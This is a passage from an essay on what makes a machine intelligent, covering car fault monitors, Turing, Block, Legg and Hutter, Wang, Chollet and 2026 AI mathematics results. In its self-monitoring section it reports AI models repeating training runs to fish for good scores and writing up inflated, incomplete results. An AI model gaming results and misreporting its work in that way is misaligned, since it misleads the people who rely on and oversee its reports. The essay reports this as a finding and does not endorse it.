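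The case for monitoring one's knowledge is stronger. A program that never detects gaps in its information will plan a journey without looking up the timetable. But a fixed habit could replace much of this monitoring. A program could look up every timetable and test all the code it writes without estimating when it is likely to be wrong. This would waste a lot of time, and the answers to some questions can't be looked up, so I would call this kind of monitoring very helpful, but I would not call it necessary.

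Self-monitoring can let people rely on a system much more, even if it doesn't make the system any better at solving problems. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it can flag 15 of its 20 errors as doubtful, along with 5 correct answers, then 75 of the 80 unflagged answers are right, or about 94%.

Capable models often lack this ability to monitor themselves. Lindsey notes that they sometimes claim knowledge they don't have, or deny knowledge they do have. A recent experiment seems at first to be a more dramatic example. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique, and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed,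 and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both models' write-ups nevertheless inflated the results and overstated the novelty of the methods.

The inflation came from repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was cheating, confusion or incoherence.

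This makes the experiment weak evidence that the models misjudged themselves, because at some point they had judged the reruns correctly, but that judgement did not reach the write-up. The effect is much the same for someone relying on the report. In a car, what the software detects and what it reports are almost the same thing, because the mechanic reads the same fault code that the software stored. A general-purpose model can detect one thing and write another. The car's reports match what it detects because its software can do so little, which would be a strange reason to call it intelligent.

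### From a warning light to sentience

People who are impressed by self-monitoring sometimes conclude that the machine must feel something. The forum contributor in *What is intelligence* who saw a "sentient quality" in the "Check Engine Soon" light relied on a loose definition of "sentient", but also argued that the light is a form of self-preservation because it sends the driver to a mechanic. The light does help preserve the car, but regulators required it in order to reduce smog, and it only protects the car if the driver responds. If the driver ignores it, the car does nothing else to preserve itself.

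A system's reports are a poor guide to its feelings, even if it can talk. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara used a "pain direction" that other researchers had found in language models. This is a pattern of activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. When Ferrara added it to Qwen2.5 32B, the model did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, although a probe could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials with the pain pattern, compared with 16 to 29% with a sadness pattern.

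None of this shows that the model was in pain, since "pain" is the researchers' name for a pattern they found using sentences about pain. But it undermines the forum argument, which assumes that reporting and feeling go together. A car reports a fault and presumably feels nothing, so a report is not good evidence of feeling. And a model with a state that mattered to it might well not report that state.

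One could instead check whether the car meets the conditions set by scientific theories of consciousness. In *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007), Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argue that networks of fewer than ten neurons can meet the conditions many theories propose, such as feedback between neurons or a system's representation of its own states. For example, if one neuron fires when light falls on it and a second fires whenever the first does, the second neuron's activity represents, in a minimal sense, a state of the network itself. Either such tiny networks are conscious, which hardly anyone believes, or the theories leave something out. A memory checksum raises the same difficulty for any theory that requires only self-representation.

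Some theorists accept the first option. Under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts act as a whole, very small systems could be minimally conscious. Another reply is that many of these theories were meant to explain a difference within the human brain. An experimenter flashes a word so briefly that a person sees it on some trials and misses it on others, then looks for what differs in the brain. If feedback makes the difference there, it does so in a brain that already has everything else consciousness requires. Similarly, a spark can explain why one gas-filled room exploded and another did not, but it would not cause an explosion in a room without gas. The small network may have feedback but lack the other things consciousness requires.

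I think this reply lets the theories avoid the absurd conclusion and also stops us from inferring sentience from a warning light, because nobody has shown that a car has the rest of what is needed. But until someone works out what the rest is, we can no longer use such a theory to tell whether any machine is conscious, including an engine computer or a general-purpose AI model.

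## Whether the intelligence belongs to the machine or to its engineers

A machine can diagnose itself well and still deserve none of the credit, if engineers worked out everything it does. This is Meyer's view of the bearing monitor, and he thinks that machines in general only mimic human knowledge within a very narrow field. His argument rests on two premises:

- People fixed every response that the machine makes.
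- A response that people fixed shows their intelligence, not the machine's.

If both are true, nothing the machine does shows any intelligence of its own. But people can determine a response either by choosing it or by building something that is bound to produce it. Engineers chose P0301 as the code for a misfire in cylinder 1, so they knew the response before any car gave it. Someone who writes a program to find the millionth prime number also determines the answer, but may not know that it is 15,485,863. Meyer's argument is much more convincing for answers that people chose than for answers that merely follow from what they built.

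### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), made a similar point about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", which included following an analysis but not anticipating new mathematical truths. She did expect it to influence science indirectly, because people would see a subject in a new light when they rearranged its formulas to suit the machine, but the new ideas would still be theirs. Her remark is consistent with a program finding the millionth prime, since a programmer can know how to order a calculation without knowing the result.

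Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in the paper that proposed the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could think for itself, but said this did not show that it couldn't. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the engine could have done so too.

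Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher, or from well-known general principles. Others claim that machines never surprise anyone, but Turing replied that they surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that being surprised by another person or a book takes just as creative a mind.

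Turing attributed the objection to the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, working out consequences would have no merit. But engineers can know exactly how each part of a device should behave and still take hours to find the broken one.

Surprise is a poor sign of intelligence. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones. He was making a different point, that the laws behind behaviour are hard to discover. But every reply would be a surprise, and nobody would call the program clever. Surprise shows at most that people did not foresee an answer, and bad answers can be as hard to foresee as good ones.

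Turing's reply about learning is stronger. He proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had tried this with a simple machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. To explain the apparent paradox of a machine changing rules that are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, Turing argued that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, and he suggested a parallel with the US Constitution. In a neural network, for example, the training procedure can stay the same while the numbers it adjusts change.

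Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, though still able to predict some of its behaviour. He thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The people who train a neural network give orders about how to adjust it, but not about how the finished network should solve any particular problem.

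### A machine that looks up every reply

The Turing test depends only on what a machine says, not on where its replies come from. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that this is a mistake. He first improved the test by removing the judge, because people are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so a message containing "father" might prompt a question about the person's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

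Without the judge, the test becomes a definition. Conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. Block then describes a machine that meets the definition but, he argues, has no intelligence:

- Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
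- Someone types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence.
- The person replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth, and so on.

The machine can discuss anything for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers came up with every clever remark. He concludes that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself, a view he calls psychologism. This view does not require a machine to think as people do. Block would still count Martians as intelligent if they reasoned by quite different methods, since he excludes only certain kinds of process, such as looking up the whole conversation.

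Block uses the case of Jones to argue that he is not inventing a new meaning for "intelligent". Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Once people know this, they stop treating his games as evidence of intelligence, without changing what they mean by the word.

Block rejects Meyer's general conclusion, even though his own machine seems to be an ideal example of it. He considers the objection that, by the same reasoning, all machine intelligence would belong to programmers. He replies that an intelligent machine would presumably have general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is not our parents'. If his table-searching machine makes a good pun, by contrast, the programmers can say which of them thought of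 it. A useful test of who deserves credit for an answer is therefore whether any particular person thought of it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, it has nothing to say once the hour is over. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test lasting 500 years. This is a fair reply about the time limit, but it also shows how unusual his machine is, because a person can start another conversation after an hour, while the machine would need a much larger table.

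### Why nobody could build it

The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Suppose that a person can choose from only 1,000 sentences at each turn, and that the table holds one reply for every possible conversation so far. It needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, 1 million for the second, 1 billion for the third, and 1,000ⁿ for turn n. Turn 27 alone would need 10⁸¹ replies, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

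Block considers more realistic figures. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. Storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each remark, would take much less space, but if the person typed half of the sentences, the tree would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies for the last turn.

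Block replies to the objection that such a machine is physically impossible by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. He compares this to a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive, which we could reject without having a better one. He also suggests that the laws of physics might permit his machine if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible.

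More realistically, Block thinks a smaller version of the machine might imitate ordinary conversation. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and copy people's habit of getting bored and rambling. It could also combine a few stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. But Block admits that tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, because the point of his machine is to "substitute memory for intelligence".

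Another response adds a condition to the definition. Newell and Simon had described the task of intelligence as averting exponential explosions of search, so we could require a machine to give sensible replies without such an explosion. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, because the new condition is about what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the condition is hard to word. Some version of his machine might qualify if it only has to postpone the explosion, but requiring intelligence to avoid the explosion altogether might rule out people.

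Block's argument is a good objection to the definition, but it gives us little reason to distrust good behaviour in machines that exist. A computer that fits inside a building cannot hold 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. If it talks sensibly for an hour about whatever people raise, it must be producing many of its replies by some process other than looking them up. Its conversation is therefore good evidence of such a process, though it doesn't by itself reveal what the process is.

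### Fault codes and fault combinations

A car's table of fault codes works as a lookup table because its domain is tiny. GM's three-cylinder car needed only four misfire codes. The table also avoids Block's combinatorial explosion by treating faults one at a time, so twice as many faults need only twice as many codes. But engineers have not worked out what most combinations of faults would look like. A device with 50 parts has 1,225 possible pairs of broken parts and 19,600 possible groups of three.

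A model-based diagnoser can name any of these combinations that its description can represent, as it did with pairs of parts in the five-part circuit. With the fault monitor, an engineer decided in advance that a particular signal means a misfire in cylinder 1, code P0301. The diagnoser can conclude that parts 14 and 37 are both faulty without anyone having decided which signals mean that. The engineers wrote the description of the parts and the method of reasoning from it, but the program worked out the diagnosis.

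Meyer is therefore right about the fault monitor, whose diagnoses were people's ideas, but his argument does not apply to the diagnoser. Reaching its own diagnoses is not enough to make the diagnoser intelligent, however. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and its answer does not come from a person either. Block thought that intelligence required a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles for learning and problem solving, and admitted that he could not say much more. The diagnoser has more of this richness than the calculator, since it considers rival explanations and chooses measurements to decide between them, but it uses its principles only to diagnose faults.

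### A conjecture that people expected to be true

Meyer says that a diagnostic system "cannot exceed its programming". He was writing about the maintenance software of 2016, so it would be unfair to read this as a prediction about later AI models. But as a general principle about machines, his claim has faced two demanding tests in 2026.

In May, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs. A suitable square grid gives slightly more. If we write the grid's number of pairs as n¹⁺ᵉ, then e is positive but shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that e must shrink to zero in every arrangement. The model found an infinite family of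 arrangements in which e stays above a fixed positive number.

According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the OpenAI model's proof. Nobody at OpenAI could have stored the answer in the model, because nobody knew it, and most people who had worked on the problem expected the opposite result. The company had not trained the general-purpose model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026) describes the request as "a straightforward query to a chatbot".

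Ashby pointed out that it is easy to produce answers but hard to select the right ones. If the model had written thousands of proofs, nearly all of them bad, and a mathematician had picked out the good one, much of the credit would belong to the mathematician. But *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the nine mathematicians' account, states that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people later worked with another OpenAI system to improve the exposition. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that one of the nine, Daniel Litt, called the result "produced autonomously by an AI".

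Alon, Bloom and their colleagues say that the model's argument relies crucially on ideas that can be traced, at least in retrospect, to earlier mathematicians, including Golod and Shafarevich. But these mathematicians had not applied their ideas to unit distances in this way. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and we don't usually give the earlier authors all the credit for a new theorem.

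A later experiment makes it less likely that the result depended on a hidden contribution from OpenAI's staff. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the same problem to a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. Their software ran 15 rounds of exploration and carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The resulting 22-page draft used the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. The researchers designed this process and chose the problem after learning that an AI had solved it, but they report that the system reached the approach independently.

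### A proof with a human guide

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and it helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

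People contributed more to this proof than to the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He was impressed, for example, by Claude's suggestion for a sum over numbers up to X. The argument repeats a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested repeating it √X times, which would be 1,000 times if X were a million.

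Credit for the ideas is therefore divided. The choice of problem and the original strategy were largely Alpöge's, and the √X was Claude's. Two human co-authors might divide a proof in the same way, and one author's contribution would not show that the other lacked intelligence.

The proof also bears out Turing's remark about teachers who don't know what is going on inside their machines. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the day after its release (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still took thirteen intermediate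 claims as given, though these gaps are in the guide, not in the Lean proof. At that point, mathematicians knew that Claude's proof was right but could not follow all of it. Engineers, by contrast, can usually explain why a fault monitor gave a particular code, because they wrote the comparison that produced it.

### What counts as a machine's programming

Both results refute the premise that people fix every response a machine makes, if fixing a response means choosing it. No one had chosen the arrangements that disproved Erdős's conjecture, or the √X. The premise remains true of many simpler machines:

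| System | What people supplied | Did someone choose the particular answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | the rule for switching the heat on and off | yes |
| Fault monitor | the tests, limits and codes | yes |
| Block's machine | every conversation | yes |
| Model-based diagnoser | a description of the parts and a method of reasoning | no |
| General-purpose AI model | the training procedure, most of the training text and the request | not for a new proof |

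The results don't refute the weaker claim that people built the machines and designed the training that made these answers possible. Someone could therefore defend Meyer by counting the trained network, and everything that follows from it, as the machine's "programming". On that reading, no machine could exceed its programming, whatever it did. The principle would apply equally to a bearing monitor and a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis, so it would no longer be a reason to think the bearing monitor lacks intelligence.

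Meyer's other premise is that a response fixed by people shows only their intelligence. This is reasonable when people chose the response, which is why engineers deserve the credit for a correct fault code, and neither result counts against it. But the premise is hard to believe when people only built the system that found the answer. OpenAI's engineers knew how to train a model, but this did not include knowing how to disprove Erdős's conjecture. If the disproof showed only their intelligence, a student's first theorem would show only the teachers' intelligence.

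## Breadth and learning as criteria of intelligence

A model-based diagnoser reaches conclusions that no engineer chose, but it can only diagnose, and it does not improve with experience. A car's fault monitor has the same two limitations. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, and it learned nearly all of its abilities. Several researchers have therefore defined intelligence by breadth or learning, and three of their definitions are precise enough to apply to a car.

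### Success in many environments

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2006) looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. They found three elements: an agent, surroundings that may surprise it, and a goal. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". McCarthy's definition also includes achieving goals, but it doesn't explicitly require a wide range of environments.

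To express this mathematically, they describe the agent and its environment as taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward stands in for the goal, as treats do when people train a dog. One example, which would suit a thermostat, gives a reward of 1 for the observation "warm", 0.3 for "hot", and 0 for "cold" and "roasting". Control engineers use the same framework under different names to describe a controller and the machine it controls.

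The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ is an environment, which can be anything whose behaviour a program could calculate, including the odds in a game of chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
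- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k from 1 to 4, but then gives 58. People consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

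Specialized systems do badly on this measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. 90% of the time, the learner picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. It would play chess very badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher, and planning ahead raises the score again. AIXI gets the maximum score. It is a theoretical agent, impossible to build, that considers every possible environment and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

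Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Similarly, a mechanic could adjust to an engine with an unfamiliar arrangement of cylinders, but a fault monitor would need new software.

### How a change of language reverses the ranking

Suppose the sum covers only four environments, with complexities of 2, 3, 3 and 4 bits, and the last is engine monitoring. (Real environments would need far longer programs.) Their weights are 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.0625. A specialist that earns 0.95 at engine monitoring and nothing elsewhere scores 0.95 × 0.0625, or about 0.059. A generalist that earns 0.6 in every environment scores 0.6 times the total weight of 0.5625, or about 0.338, which is more than five times the specialist's score even though the generalist is much worse at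 engine monitoring.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, however. Someone could design a language with a built-in one-bit command for engine monitoring, at the cost of making other programs slightly longer:

| Environment | K in first language | Weight | K in second language | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Guessing game | 3 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.0625 |
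| Maze | 3 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| Engine monitoring | 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Specialist's score** | | **0.059** | | **0.475** |
| **Generalist's score** | | **0.338** | | **0.45** |

The specialist is now ahead, although neither machine has changed. The formula permits both languages because it requires only a language in which people can write any program.

For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching languages can change any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. A difference of 30 bits is trivial if a file's shortest description is a million bits long. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the complexity is an exponent, so 30 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

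The score depends heavily on the choice of language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any agent a computer can run, there is a language in which its score is as close as you like to the maximum. This is true even of an agent that does nothing, so it is also true of a fault monitor. An AIXI that gets the maximum score in one language can score almost zero in another.

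The proof uses an environment designed to favour one agent. The environment is normal as long as an agent behaves exactly like the favoured one, but after the first deviation it gives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". They then choose a language in which this environment has a very short description, so that it dominates the sum. Every agent that departs from the favoured behaviour therefore loses nearly all of its score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

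Legg and Hutter had anticipated a milder form of the problem. They suggested using only simple reference languages, and expected that the choice among them would make little difference to highly intelligent machines. In 2006 they conceded that the choice could matter for agents less complex than the reference machine itself, which might well include thermostats and fault monitors. In the longer paper they add that the ranking of their simple example agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine.

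Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to say which languages are natural. One attempt looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate each other, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only languages that have short translators to and from some standard language, but choosing the standard raises the same problem.

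Leike and Hutter also proved that we cannot avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. No agent outranks another in this sense, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. People therefore have to decide which environments matter when they compare a fault monitor with a general-purpose model. Breadth can still serve as a criterion, since most people would readily agree that monitoring one engine should not count for more than writing, planning and mathematics put together, but that judgement comes from people rather than from the formula.

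*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different concern about the weights: an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. One hundred bits is about as much information as 13 characters of plain text. Engine diagnosis surely needs a longer description, given that Ford used 282 pages to summarize one year's systems. On this measure, skill at diagnosing engines would add almost nothing to any agent's score, whether the agent is a fault monitor or an experienced mechanic.

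### A score that nobody can calculate

Another well-known drawback of the formula is that no program can calculate K in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that works, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method exists for determining whether they will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no regularity that would let anyone compress it. Nobody can check for every regularity, but statisticians can check for many. If we defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all. A definition of intelligence tied to a fixed set of problems would have the same weakness, because engineers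 could build a machine for exactly those problems.

They also suggest replacing K with something a computer can calculate. One candidate, Leonid Levin's measure, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30. The search can then exclude very slow programs. The earlier C-Test used this measure to grade puzzles for people. Continuing "a, d, g, j" (with m) has a complexity of 9, while continuing "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (with g), which interleaves two sequences, has a complexity of 12. To estimate an agent's intelligence, researchers could generate many environments at random, measure how well the agent does in each, and weight the results by complexity.

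Approximating the score is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can calculate it. It doesn't help with the choice of language, because every approximation has to use some language too.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Legg and Hutter judge a machine by its results, regardless of how it achieves them. They accept that a gigantic lookup table like Block's would be intelligent if it performed well in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter use such a table in a proof that a program storing AIXI's first moves can score almost as well as AIXI.

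Wang takes nearly the opposite view. He defines intelligence as the ability of a system that processes information to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Three conditions make knowledge and resources insufficient:

- The system is finite, so it has to manage its limited speed and memory.
- It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless.
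- It is open, so there is no restriction on what people can tell it or ask it to do, provided that they put it in a form it can accept.

A fault monitor meets the first two conditions to a modest degree. A misfire monitor, for example, has only milliseconds between firings. But it isn't open, because nobody can give it a new kind of problem. This is why Wang distinguishes insufficient resources from merely limited ones. A system with limited abilities can always cope if it accepts only tasks it already knows how to do, and engineers design fault monitors this way.

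Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and to decide how to allocate limited resources. It has to happen within the lifetime of one system. If a manufacturer finds that its misfire limits were too strict and relaxes them in next year's cars, it improves the product line without any car adapting. A system that adjusts sensibly to its experience is still adaptive even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse.

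Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent choice can fail in a particular case. They imagine someone who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever says yes gets the note. By the 13th note, an intelligent person will have learned to say yes, but this time the questioner responds to a yes by shooting them. A less intelligent person who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice. Their formula allows for such cases by averaging performance over many environments, because simple patterns continue in most of them.

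Wang defines the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. By this definition, a fixed monitor that caught every misfire for twenty years would have no intelligence, while a learner that caught half of them and slowly improved would have some. He adds that fixed abilities are often better, because in a stable environment a system that does not adapt is usually simpler and more efficient. A mass-produced engine is a good example of such an environment, since engineers know its likely faults before production starts.

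### Whether resources belong in the definition

Wang has criticized Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and they have criticized his. Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if the limits are unavoidable, there is no need to mention them. If the limits are avoidable, because someone invents a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

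Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. He adds that AIXI essentially examines every possibility and picks the best, which people don't usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

The objection that resource limits are superfluous is weaker than it looks, because Legg and Hutter's framework leaves out how long an agent takes to act. Their agent is a mathematical function from past events to the next action, and the environment waits for each action. A program that took a century to recognize a misfire would earn the same reward as one that took a millisecond. In a real engine, the next cylinder fires whether or not the software is ready. The example of the rat also misses Wang's point. He requires systems to cope with too little time and knowledge, which both the rat and the human would have to do. He does not rank them by how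 much they achieve per gram of brain.

Legg and Hutter's example of an unlimited computer does apply to Wang's definition. A machine that could instantly work out the best action in any situation would never need to adapt, so Wang would have to say that it was computing but not being intelligent. Many people would find that strange. But Wang agrees with Legg and Hutter about what such a machine could do, and they consider getting the most intelligence from a given amount of computing a key goal of AI. Much of their dispute is therefore verbal in Chalmers's sense. The rest is about which concept is more fruitful, to use Carnap's term, for people who have to build something.

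### Why skill alone can mislead

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (the knowledge it started with), its experience, and how difficult it was to generalize from that experience to the new tasks.

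Chollet does not measure intelligence by skill alone because people can make a machine skilled without making it more intelligent. They can program the skill in, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue and as car makers do with fault monitors, or train the machine on so many examples that it rarely meets anything unfamiliar. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues warn that a system with unlimited data and computing power can pass a test of skill by brute force.

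Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of misfires in a new type of engine. One needed ten recordings of that engine to do so, while the other needed 100,000. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent if both began with the same knowledge. If engineers had already given the first detector the correct limits for that engine, it would have had little to learn from the recordings, and needing fewer of them would not make it more intelligent.

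Agents that are equally skilled at a task can also differ in breadth. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) simulated agents that had to choose an action using one relevant piece of information and ignoring an irrelevant one. One agent learned the rule, while another memorized all four combinations, and both performed perfectly in training. Djordjevic then tested them in 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information. On a scale from 0 to 1 for success across environments, the agent that had learned the rule scored 1.00 and the one that had memorized scored 0.54.

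Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out that Chollet's framework does not quantify how hard it is to generalize to a new task. They propose comparing each new task with the most similar one the system trained on. This works for tasks that can be written as programs in a restricted language they designed, but it is harder to say how similar a loose hose is to a broken switch.

A system that has finished learning is another difficult case for Chollet's definition. Djordjevic separates how efficiently a system acquires useful knowledge from how much it can do with the knowledge it has. When learning stops, the efficiency falls to zero, but the system may still be able to do a lot. Some people with brain injuries can no longer form lasting new memories, yet they still hold conversations and solve problems, and we don't conclude that they have no intelligence. Chollet's definition therefore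 seems to capture the ability to learn, which is one important part of intelligence, but to leave out the ability to use what one has already learned.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning while limiting the advantages of prior knowledge and practice. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and to be new to the test-taker.

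ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes these versions in its *Leaderboard* as measuring passive intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is interactive. It puts the test-taker into a turn-based game without instructions or a stated goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation lists four abilities the test requires: exploring to obtain information, building a model that predicts what will happen, identifying a goal when rewards are rare, and planning how to reach it.

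These are the main results from 2026:

| Test | Who or what took it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, annual contest | Yi-Chia Chen's system | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, annual contest | Tufa Labs' system | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup that preserves the model's reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup that preserves the model's reasoning | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |
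| ARC-AGI-3 | People | can solve every game |

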